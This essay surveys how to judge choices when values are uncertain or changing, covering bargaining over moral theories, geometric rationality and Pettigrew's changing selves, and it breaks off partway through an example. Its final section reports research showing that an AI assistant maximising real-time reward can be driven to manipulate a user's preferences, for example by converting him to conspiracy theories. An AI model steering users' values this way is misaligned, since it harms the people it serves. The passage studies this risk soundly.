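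Gilboa and colleagues accept trade that rests on different tastes because tastes cannot be wrong. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, swapping her bananas for his apples is good for both. Two traders who disagree about the future price of oil can also both expect to gain, by swapping money they would receive if the price is high for money they would receive if it is low, but at least one of them is mistaken. Uncertainty about values can involve tastes or beliefs. If Ann comes to like income, that liking is a taste. Her credence that she will come to like it is a forecast, which can be mistaken. Her credence that land has a worth its owners ought to respect can also be mistaken, if there is a truth about the matter. A trade that depends on two people having different credences of this kind is closer to the oil bet than to the fruit swap.

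Whether the cake bet should count as a Pareto improvement depends on the purpose of calling it one. Critch and Russell want companies or states to find sharing an AI system more attractive than building separate ones. How attractive sharing is depends on what each party expects given its own beliefs, and a robot that always splits the cake gives up something both owners want. But if the claim is that the bet is good for both owners, the no-betting test gives a strong reason to reject that claim, since no single view of the cake's colour implies that both benefit.

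### When the parties cannot give exact probabilities

Perhaps these problems arise only because Alice and Bob claim to know exact probabilities. Suppose instead that each has a range of plausible ones and prefers an option only if it is at least as good by all of them. Danan and colleagues showed that society can then respect every unanimous preference without ignoring anyone's tastes, but only if at least one probability is plausible to everybody. If Alice thinks the chance of red is between 45% and 95%, and Bob thinks it is between 5% and 55%, the overlap from 45% to 55% is enough. (This theorem and the next assume that for each person there are outcomes that only that person cares about.)

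Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds that overlap is not enough when some probabilities are more plausible than others. In this model, a person considers f at least as good as g if, for every probability p,

expected utility of f by p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g by p.

The number c(p) is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones, so an unlikely p has less power to block a preference. Nakamura proves that if society respects unanimity, its own c₀ must satisfy

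c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ × cᵢ(p)

for every person i and every p, where αᵢ is the weight of that person's utility. Since c₀ has to be zero for some p, everyone with a positive weight must count that same p among their most plausible. If Alice finds 50% most plausible and Bob finds 51% most plausible, society has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise. People who are unsure what Ann will value are unlikely to agree that closely.

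Kurata and Nakamura consider what society should do when people withhold judgement. Their Pareto* principle says that if nobody considers X at least as good as Y, then society shouldn't either. This creates spurious unanimity even among people with identical beliefs, although the principle sounds modest. Suppose two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. There are two possible states, and both politicians think the probability of the first is somewhere between 20% and 80%. In the first state, the reform is worth 30 to one politician and −70 to the other. In the second, these values are swapped.

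The politician who benefits in the first state gives that state a probability of 80%, so for that politician the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = +10. The other politician gives the first state a probability of 20%, and the reform is worth +10 to them too. Neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, so by Pareto* society can't either. But the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 in both states. Pareto* thus prevents society from preferring the status quo, even though each politician favors the reform because of a belief that the other would count against it.

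Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto*, society can take account of more than one person's tastes only if those people share a single exact probability. So "nobody is sure that the old arrangement is at least as good" is a poor reason to call a change a Pareto improvement.

The difficulty disappears if Pareto* applies only to people with common tastes. Suppose two advisers both want what is best for Ann, and her sale is worthwhile if her chance of coming to want income is at least 3/8. One adviser thinks the chance is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the other thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.35, so neither would say that selling is at least as good as keeping the field. According to Kurata and Nakamura's second theorem, for every pair of probabilities, one plausible to each adviser, the combined range must include some weighted average of the two. Any weighted average of 0.3 and 0.2 is below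 3/8, so Ann can't adopt 0.6 as her only estimate, and no range that meets this condition allows her to say that selling is at least as good as keeping the field.

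## Bargaining between possible values

The mixture lemma treated a compromise between two people as one agent's uncertainty between two outlooks. Some philosophers do the reverse and treat one person's uncertainty as a negotiation between several people. They imagine each of Ann's possible value functions as a party with its own interests, and ask what deal the parties would make before anyone knows which values she will hold. This might avoid both the common scale that averaging needs and the deadlock that results from giving every function a veto.

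### A parliament of theories

In a blog post called *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament as a model for moral uncertainty. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, said the metaphor seemed roughly right but left a good deal open.

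The voting rule, for instance, can determine whether the delegates compromise. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in her income function and 0.4 in her land function. Each function assigns 10 to its own highest-ranked option and 0 to the other's, and a compromise is worth 7 by the income function and 6 by the land function. Under majority rule the income delegates always win, so they have no reason to accept the compromise. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. The income delegates then expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 from a vote and the land delegates expect 0.4 × 10 = 4, so both groups do better with the compromise.

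The delegates could receive money instead of votes. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version in which each theory's delegate gets a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory, and the delegates then bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor whose theories disagree only about which charity to support. It discusses a proposal that she give 60% of her donations to global health.

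### What happens without an agreement

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with a version of the Nash bargaining solution. For each value function, they take the option's gain over a disagreement point, which represents what happens without a deal. They raise each gain to the power of the person's credence in that function and choose the option with the largest product:

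(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂.

As in Nash's original version, the choice doesn't depend on the units. It also doesn't depend on how finely Ann divides her values. If she splits the income function into two identical copies, with a credence of 0.3 in each, the product stays the same because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. My Favourite Theory lacks this second property, because the same split would make the land function, at 0.4, her most credible one.

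But Ann's value functions cannot walk out of a negotiation, so it is unclear what the disagreement point should be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- The worst available result by each function.
- A lottery that selects each function's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that function.
- Something fixed independently of the options, such as doing nothing.

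Suppose Ann has equal credence in her two functions and can sell the field, keep it, or let a lottery decide. If the disagreement point is the worst result by each function, selling with probability t gains 10t by the income function and 6(1 − t) by the land function. The product of these gains is largest when t is ½, so she should toss a fair coin. This would still be true if the loss were −600 instead of −6. But if the disagreement point is keeping the field, any chance of a sale is a loss by the land function, so she should keep it.

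This matters for claims of Pareto improvement because the solution guarantees only that the outcome is at least as good as the disagreement point by every function. By the land function, the coin toss is worth 3 less than keeping the field. If Ann would keep the field without a deal, the coin toss is therefore worse under one possible value, even though it results from a bargain.

The disagreement point also affects how much influence an improbable theory has. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that there are about 10¹⁹ of them. If she maximises expected value, she may have to devote nearly all her time and money to insects. If she uses bargaining instead, has only two options, and takes each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, she chooses the option favoured by a theory with 1% credence with a probability of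 only 1%.

Other disagreement points give the improbable theory much more power. Suppose the theory with 99% credence assigns 1 to its preferred option, 0 to the other option and −1,000 to disagreement. The theory with 1% credence assigns 1 to its own preferred option and 0 to both the other option and disagreement. The product is then largest when the improbable theory's preferred option is chosen for certain, because disagreement is so bad according to the more probable theory that its bargaining position is very weak.

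### One decision or many

The result of bargaining also depends on how many decisions the bargain covers. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one:

| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
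|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | +10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, starting from the worst results, she tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations of choices are equally likely, so the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, each decision follows the theory that gives it more weight, so she lets two people die and reduces extinction risk. This outcome is worth 9 on both theories.

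A single bargain over everything Jenny will ever decide would include all such exchanges, but nobody could carry it out. If she instead maximises expected value on a fixed scale, with any exchange rate between 1:19 and 19:1, she would reach the same good compromise in this case by taking the decisions one at a time.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes a similar problem for two people dividing some tokens. An equal division looks Pareto-optimal if we consider only the tokens. But if one person cares much more about the tokens, both may prefer that this person take them all and pay the other.

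### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

Bargaining seems to explain why people who are unsure about their values like to hedge. James, a donor in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, has some credence in a theory on which helping poor people does far more good than helping animals, and some in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the good he does is proportional to the money he spends, maximising expected value never gives him a reason to prefer splitting the money between the two causes. The bargaining solution, with each theory's gains measured from its worst result, gives each cause a share equal to his credence in the theory that favours it.

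But under this solution, a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one cause is just as good as the split, because the two options have the same expected value according to each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. Partly for this reason, and partly because of cases like Jenny's, they tentatively concluded in 2019 that at least one version of maximising expected value was better. In the published version of the paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) call this an open question.

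### An agreement made in advance

Splitting the money and tossing a coin are no longer equivalent if money has diminishing returns. Ann's later values can then take the place of the coin. Suppose she will inherit one unit of money and spend all of it on whatever she cares about by then, with equal chances of wanting income and caring about the land. By the income function, utility is the square root of what she spends on herself. By the land function, it is the square root of what she spends on the land. She could instead commit herself now to spending half on each, whatever she comes to value:

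| | If she comes to want income | If she comes to care about the land | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, by the income function | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No agreement, by the land function | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal split, by the income function | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equal split, by the land function | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If we apply each value function to both states, the agreement raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.71 under each function, so it is an improvement under every possible value. But if we evaluate each state by the values Ann holds in it, her utility is 1 without the agreement and 0.71 with it, so the agreement is worse in both states.

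Ann can't settle this by finding a common scale or forming better credences. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will want income. An agreement to spend 90% on herself and 10% on the land raises her expected utility from 0.9 to 0.95 by the income function and from 0.1 to 0.32 by the land function. In each state, however, she does worse by the values she then holds than she would without the agreement.

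The agreement clearly makes sense for two people. Suppose a relative will leave the money to either Ann or Ben, with equal chances, and each has a project that the other does not care about. Whoever does not inherit will still want money for their own project. Both expect 0.71 if they agree to share and 0.5 if they don't, so the agreement is a Pareto improvement in expectation. It works like insurance, since the heir gives up 0.29 and the other person gains 0.71. But if each were 90% sure of inheriting, both would expect 0.9 without the agreement and would refuse it.

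If Ann is the only person affected, nobody has to be disappointed if she comes to want income and spends nothing on the land. The zeros in the table matter only if her utility functions represent more than how content she will be later. Otherwise, the agreement leaves her 0.29 worse off.

If Ann is unsure which values are correct, her decision should depend on how far she trusts her later judgement. Suppose the two functions are equally likely to be the correct one, and her later values match the correct one with probability a, whichever it is. Without the agreement, her expected utility by the correct function is a, because she spends everything on the right thing with probability a and nothing on it otherwise. With the agreement, it is 0.71.

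If her later values are certain to be correct, she loses 0.29 by making the agreement, the same result as when we judge each state by the values she holds in it. If they have a 50% chance of being correct, she gains 0.21, the same result as when we apply both functions to both states. She should make the agreement if she thinks her later values have less than about a 71% chance of being correct.

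### Averaging geometrically over values

Scott Garrabrant has proposed a rule that includes this kind of bargaining in a more general theory. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a group of methods that tend to maximise a geometric average. With weights p and 1 − p, the arithmetic average of a and b is pa + (1 − p)b, and their geometric average is a^p × b^(1 − p). Applied to Ann, the rule has two steps:

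1. For each value function, calculate expected utility over the facts in the ordinary way. Call the results E₁ and E₂.
2. Combine them with a geometric average, E₁^p₁ × E₂^p₂, using the credences as weights.

This is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula with the disagreement point set at zero. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising p₁ log E₁ + p₂ log E₂.

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in the income function and 0.4 in the land function. She spends a share x of her money on herself and the rest on the land, and by each function utility equals the share spent on what that function concerns. The arithmetic average is

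0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is largest when she spends everything on herself. The geometric average is

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4,

which is largest when x is 0.6. It is about 0.51 for this 60/40 split and 0 if she spends everything on one thing. If we double the numbers in the land function, the arithmetic rule tells her to spend everything on the land, but the geometric rule still recommends 60/40.

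In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), Garrabrant defends the rule as a compromise between a utilitarian, who averages everyone's expected utility as Harsanyi's observer does, and an egalitarian, who follows maximin. Both approaches can favor one person because of the scale of his utilities. The utilitarian gives nearly everything to Cookie Monster if he gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, while the egalitarian gives nearly everything to Oscar the Grouch if nothing can raise his utility much above zero. The geometric rule avoids this because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change its recommendation.

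Garrabrant also proves that there is always a scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can make the same choice, if we know each person's zero and everyone can gain at once. In Ann's case, we can divide the income utilities by 0.6 and the land utilities by 0.4. The 60/40 split is then worth 1 by both functions. Any other split is worth less than 1 by one of them, so the egalitarian prefers 60/40. The utilitarian's weighted average is 1 for every split, so 60/40 is as good as any other. We derived this scale from the choice it is supposed to justify, so it is not evidence of how the two functions really compare.

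Garrabrant uses the geometric average only for some kinds of uncertainty. If Ann also used it for uncertainty about facts, any chance of a result worth zero would make the whole option worth zero. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, he says the results of a related rule depend on where one draws the line between uncertainty within and across hypotheses, because the possibilities within a hypothesis act as a voting bloc.

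The rule also leaves open how to evaluate Ann's inheritance. If we apply each value function to both states, the agreement raises the geometric average from 0.5 to 0.71. If we use only the values she holds in each state, each state is worth 1 without the agreement, so the average is already 1.

### Giving up Independence

The geometric rule can prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes, so it conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) retells Garrabrant's example of a married couple. The husband wants to live in Boston and the wife in Atlanta, but the husband may get the chance to move them both to San Francisco, which he would like much more. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the chance of San Francisco is 80% and the two spouses have equal weight:

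| | Husband | Wife | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.6 | 2 | 4.15 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 4.25 |

San Francisco is worth 10 to him and 2 to her. Boston is better than Atlanta if these are the only options. When the couple adds the same 80% chance of San Francisco to both, Atlanta becomes better. The husband already expects so much from San Francisco that it seems fair to let the wife have the city she prefers if the move to San Francisco falls through.

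A bookmaker might try to exploit this by waiting until San Francisco falls through and then offering to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee. If they looked only at the remaining options, they would pay, even though they could have planned on Boston for free. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they chose Atlanta as part of a policy that was fair to both of them.

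Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that their solution also violates Independence. They don't regard this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from maximising expected value must violate at least one of the expected-utility axioms.

The couple could also keep most of what they want without giving up Independence. The geometric rule's weights, like the Nash solution's, depend on the options. At the chosen options, one unit of the wife's utility counts as much as 1.5 units of the husband's when only Boston and Atlanta are available, and about 3.7 units when San Francisco is possible. If the couple use the geometric rule once, to choose their policy, they can fix the rate at 3.7 and maximise the weighted sum from then on. Atlanta is then worth 1 + 3.7 × 3 = 12.1 and Boston 3 + 3.7 × 2 = 10.4, so they have no reason to pay the bookmaker. They satisfy Independence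 in every later choice, although the rate depends on the options they had at the start.

### Where to put the zero

The geometric rule doesn't need a common scale, but it does need a zero for each value function. Suppose we add 0.5 to every number in Ann's land function, so that spending nothing on the land is worth 0.5. The arithmetic rule is again indifferent to such a shift, but the geometric rule now maximises

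x^0.6 × (1.5 − x)^0.4,

and recommends spending 90% on herself instead of 60%. If we add 1 instead of 0.5, it recommends spending everything on herself. The better the land function rates the result of receiving nothing, the less it gets.

Negative numbers cause further trouble. If keeping the field is set as the zero, selling is worth +10 and −6, which have no meaningful geometric average. And if an option were worth −2 and −3, the product would be positive, so a careless calculation could recommend it. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that Nash bargaining avoids this by excluding any option that is worse than disagreement for some party. This rules out selling for Ann unless she moves the zero in her land function below −6.

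Garrabrant suggests that the zero might represent a default world in which everyone can get at least zero at the same time. He also thinks the geometric average works best for things that cannot be negative, such as a number of dollars or coconuts. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* objects that a person's stock of dollars can still fall. For two people, the default might be what each would have without cooperating, which is at least partly a matter of fact, but there may be no such fact for two possible value functions of one person.

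### Keeping to the deal

Garrabrant's answer to the bookmaker requires the couple to remember which policy they are following. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that they cannot make each decision in isolation, and that discovering a new option can reverse their preference between two old ones. They may also have to work out what they would have agreed to if they had thought of a possibility earlier.

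The husband may also doubt that the policy is fair once San Francisco has fallen through. He gets Atlanta, worth 1 to him, instead of Boston, worth 3, to compensate his wife for good fortune he never had. Still, he helped choose the policy, and his wife is there to hold him to it.

Ann has more difficulty explaining why she should keep a bargain between her possible values. Suppose she plans a 60/40 split and then learns for certain that she wants income. Her credence in the income function rises from 0.6 to 1, so under the geometric rule she should now spend everything on herself. To keep to the split, she has to act on credences she no longer has, for the sake of values she turned out not to hold.

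## Values that change, and choices that change them

Under a 60/40 split, Ann has to spend money on the land for the sake of values she turned out not to hold. She would have a better reason to do so if she had once held those values or were going to hold them later, because the other party to the bargain would then be Ann herself at a different age rather than someone she might have become.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes several people in this position. Their values change in different ways:

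- Values can change on their own. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, because she cared most about the emotional side of life. She no longer cares about it and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends offer her a place in a band and a university offers her a place to study physics.
- People can see a change coming. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to do this, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children.
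- The choice itself can change a person's values. Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She would find police work frustrating by her present values, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and then the work would suit her.

Each of these people could be certain about their values. Fernando may know exactly what he values now and what he will value at seventy, and still not know which values to base his decision on.

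### Are earlier and later selves parties?

If every self is a party, a change is a Pareto improvement only if it leaves no earlier or later self worse off. Blandine is then deadlocked between joining the band, which is better by her old values, and going to university, which is better by her new ones. Anyone who had ever reversed an opinion would face the same deadlock whenever the question came up again.

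It is also hard to see what Blandine's earlier self would lose. Ben has to live with the result of a bad trade, but the Blandine who wanted to be a musician will not be around to miss the band. This suggests counting only the selves who will experience the outcome.

That works well for Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension now, he will get a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would enjoy the rides today but probably won't enjoy them then. Since the point of the rides is to enjoy them, his present taste for them gives him no reason to buy the trip.

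Fernando's case is different because his wish to give isn't about his own enjoyment. The money would help people just as much even if he stopped caring about them. His present self therefore has a stake in what happens after his values change, as Ann does if she cares about the land for its own sake. Suppose the gift is worth +6 by his present values and −4 by the values he will have in retirement. Leaving his children aside, the gift is a Pareto improvement if the only parties are the charities and the Fernando who signs, but not if the retired Fernando who pays is also a party.

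Pettigrew compares Fernando to a Russian nobleman imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The nobleman is a young socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. If he does ask, she has to decide whether his younger or his older self can release her from the promise.

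Parfit also discussed two general theories that bear on her decision, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) summarise in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to later ones. According to the self-interest theory, they should choose whatever makes their lives as a whole go best, including when they currently want something else. On the first theory, the young nobleman can ignore his older self's wishes unless he cares about them now. The second theory takes the older man's interests into account, but it needs an account of what is best for someone whose values change. Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a whole life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at some particular moment.

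### Plans that a later self will not follow

People can disagree with their later selves even if their tastes never change. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz studied how this happens when people care less about benefits that are further in the future.

Suppose Ann can have a benefit of 10 next year or 14 the year after. She weights a benefit by 1 if it comes today, 0.7 if it comes in one year, and 0.53 if it comes in two. Today the two benefits are worth 7 and 7.42 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger one. But next year they will be worth 10 and 9.8, so she will take the smaller one.

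Strotz showed that people avoid such reversals only if they discount exponentially, which means multiplying the weight by the same factor for each additional year. With weights of 0.7 and 0.49, Ann would prefer the 10 both today and next year.

He also described two ways to deal with inconsistency. Ann can bind herself to her plan, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Suppose she can also have 7.2 today instead of either later benefit. If she can't bind herself, she should take it, because she can foresee that she would otherwise end up with the 10, which is worth only 7 to her now. If each self ignores benefits that are already past, the three possibilities are worth:

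| | Ann today | Ann next year | Ann in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 7.2 today | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan to wait, then take the 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Bind herself to wait for the 14 | 7.42 | 9.8 | 14 |

Binding herself is better for all three selves than taking 7.2 today. But it leaves next year's Ann 0.2 worse off than planning to wait and then giving in would. So whether the commitment is a Pareto improvement among her selves depends on what she would do without it.

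The same reversal can occur in a group whose members are all consistent. Ann's weights of 0.7 and 0.53 are the averages of the weights used by a patient person, who multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, and an impatient one, who multiplies by 0.5. If the two decide together and give their valuations equal weight every year, they will plan to wait for the 14 and then take the 10, although neither would change plans alone.

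In *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, Alcalá (2018) shows that a group that consumes and saves together can avoid this by changing its members' weights over time. Each year, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the patient person's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. Next year, a benefit of 14 one year away will be worth about 10.6 to the group, so it waits as planned. The robot that shared cakes between Alice and Bob kept to its plan in a similar way, by changing their weights according to what each had predicted.

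### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew also thinks of a person as a group, and in a later summary of the book he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves, and choosing the option with the highest expected value by that average.

If Fernando gives his present self a weight of 0.7 and his retired self 0.3, the gift is worth

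0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = +3,

so he should sign. This lets him decide despite the disagreement, but it doesn't make the gift a Pareto improvement among his selves, because the retired Fernando still loses 4. Like any average over value functions, the rule also needs a common scale.

Carroll and colleagues think the proposal is a significant step forward, but they raise two objections to the weights. One is that a person who reassesses them at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose Fernando always gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever self is deciding. When he retires, the gift will be worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, and he will want to cancel it. He could avoid this by fixing the weights for life, but then he needs a reason to keep using at seventy the weights he chose at forty. Pettigrew doesn't accept that such inconsistency is always a fault, because he argues that a person can be open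 to exploitation without being irrational.

The other objection is that a person's present utilities may already take his later selves into account. If Fernando rates the gift at +6 only because he has allowed for how he will feel in retirement, the weighted average counts the retired Fernando's loss twice. In later work on nudging, Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which express a person's values at one time, from global utilities, which give weight to the local utilities of other times. In principle, averaging only local utilities solves the problem. But someone who asks Fernando how much he wants the gift may well get his global utility, and neither of them may be able to tell how much of it reflects his concern for the future.

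### When the choice sets the probabilities

Fernando's values will change in the same way whether or not he signs. Aneri's values depend on which job she takes, and this creates a new difficulty for averaging.

Suppose that selling the field would change Ann. If she sells, she will move to the city, and there is a 90% chance that she will come to want income. If she keeps it, there is a 90% chance that she will come to care about the land. Her credence in each set of values now depends on what she expects to do. If she thinks she will sell with probability q, her credence in income values is 0.1 + 0.8q, and her expected gain from selling is

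10 × (0.1 + 0.8q) − 6 × (0.9 − 0.8q) = 12.8q − 4.4.

This is +8.4 if she is sure she will sell and −4.4 if she is sure she will keep the field, so the calculation favors whichever option she has already decided on.

Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has the opposite problem. She is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what the novel could meet. She will regret her choice whether or not she writes it. Ann would be in the same position if selling made her miss the land and staying made her long for money, again with 90% probability. Her expected gain from selling would then be 8.4 − 12.8q, where q is the probability she gives to selling. Whichever option she is sure she will take, the other looks better. The calculation is stable only when q is about 66%, where the expected gain is zero and gives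 her no reason to prefer either option.

Ann can break the circle by judging each option with the probabilities that go with it. In the case where each decision supports itself, selling is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4 and keeping the field is worth 0. But we set the value of keeping the field at zero under both functions only because the choice of zero made no difference. Now it does. Suppose the land function rates keeping the field at c and selling it at c − 6. Then

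- selling is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (c − 6) = 8.4 + 0.1c,
- keeping the field is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × c = 0.9c,

and keeping it is better if c is above 10.5. When the probabilities were the same for both options, c cancelled out. So if her choice affects her values, Ann needs a common zero as well as a common unit. She has to judge whether someone who loves the land and has it is better off than someone who wants money and doesn't have it. Pettigrew assumes a comparison of this kind in Aneri's case, where being a police officer would fit her later values slightly better than being a conservation officer fits her present ones.

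Krister Bykvist's theory of prudence relies on similar judgements. According to Carroll and colleagues, Bykvist holds that we should consider the people we could become and how each would evaluate the world they are in, rather than decide from the standpoint of a single time. For Aneri, this means asking how satisfied she would be as a police officer with a police officer's values, and as a conservation officer with the values she would have then. Carroll and colleagues object that this assumes we can trust our later selves' judgement, which is doubtful if someone has manipulated them.

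Later approval can mislead even without manipulation. Deborah, also from Pettigrew's book, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there will be no such risk if she waits three months. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap them for any other, and so will be glad she didn't wait.

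Suppose a doctor nudged Deborah to conceive now. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off, and this nudge would meet that condition. Pettigrew suggests a stronger condition, that people approve of the nudge both before and after it, which the doctor's nudge fails because Deborah objects beforehand. This is like requiring an improvement under every possible value, where the possible values are those of the person's earlier and later selves. It has the same drawback, since it would rule out many changes that people resist at first and are right to welcome later.

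### Improvement in small steps

Economists face this problem on a larger scale, because what people buy affects what they come to like. It may then seem impossible to say whether a series of changes has made anyone better off. For example, someone might prefer the country whenever she lives in town, and the town whenever she lives in the country. Each move is an improvement by the preferences she has when she makes it, but after two moves she is back where she started and has paid for both.

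Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?*, describes adaptive preferences as a tendency to value the status quo more highly than the alternatives. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he considers sequences of changes in which a person prefers each new situation to the last by the preferences she has at the time. He proves that these improvement sequences never form such a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

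Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, assumes that preferences are continuous, that people always want more of something, and that a technical condition he calls regularity holds. Under these assumptions, if improvement sequences never form a circle, there is a function V, independent of a person's current preferences, such that she can get from x to y by an improvement sequence whenever V(y) is greater than V(x). Economists can use V to rank situations even though her preferences keep changing.

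Suppose Ann's field has six plots. Selling a plot raises V by 1, but Ann dislikes departures from what she is used to, so selling n plots at once also subtracts n²/2 from what the sale is worth to her. Selling the whole field is therefore worth 6 − 18 = −12, and she refuses. Selling one plot is worth 1 − ½ = +0.5, so she agrees. After a year she is used to the smaller field, and selling another plot is again worth +0.5. In six years she has sold everything. She wouldn't buy a plot back, because that would lower V by 1 and the disruption would subtract another ½, so she doesn't cycle between selling and buying back.

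If the buyer gains from each sale, all six sales are Pareto improvements by the values Ann has when she makes them. But when Ann owned the whole field, she would have rated the final result at −12. So a series of Pareto improvements can lead to a result that, by the values held at the start, is not a Pareto improvement on the starting point. Von Weizsäcker's theorem establishes a consistent direction of progress, but it doesn't show that Ann would have been wrong to object at the start. A buyer who understood how she adapts could also use small steps to get a sale she would never have agreed to at the start.

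The philosopher Jon Elster raised a related worry in *Sour Grapes* (1983) about people whose preferences adapt without their intending it, like the fox in the fable who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. If people value what they have because they have given up on anything better, their contentment is weak evidence that they are well off.

### An assistant that can change its user

Carroll and colleagues study the case in which someone else makes the choices that change a person's values. Their subject is AI assistants. They object that designers usually train these systems to maximise a single fixed reward function, although people's preferences change and the assistant itself can influence them. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

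- a set of external states s,
- a set of cognitive states θ, which include whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions,
- a set of actions a that the assistant can take,
- the probabilities of the next s and θ, given the current ones and the assistant's action,
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which rates every step from one external state to the next.

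A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all steps, including steps at which the person is no longer in θ. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the assistant can follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob (not the Bob who shared the cake) conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates each step as follows:

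| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's natural values | +10 | −100 |
| By the conspiracy theorist's values | −100 | +100 |

One apparently sensible objective is to maximise real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing yields 10H. Always showing conspiracies yields −100 at the first step, when Bob still has his natural values, and 100 at each later step, or 100H − 200 in total. Doing nothing is therefore better over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing Bob is better over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions, deterministic transitions and no way to return from the second reward function to the first. If the highest achievable long-run average reward is greater after the influence than without it, maximising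 real-time reward favours the influence once there are enough steps.

Designers could make the assistant look only a few steps ahead, but a recommender that considers only the next click may serve clickbait, because the user loses trust only later. Looking further ahead avoids the clickbait but can make it worthwhile for the assistant to convert Bob.

A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob really gains 100 at each later step, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add rewards over time and compare them between selves. They also consider whether natural Bob would report a much larger loss if he knew how long he would remain a conspiracy theorist. But then conspiracy-theorist Bob could report larger gains, and natural Bob still larger losses, without end.

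Another of their examples makes a stronger case against real-time reward. Inaction and influence again lead to two different reward functions:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant influences |
|---|---|---|
| By the original values | 5 | 0 |
| By the influenced values | 25 | 20 |

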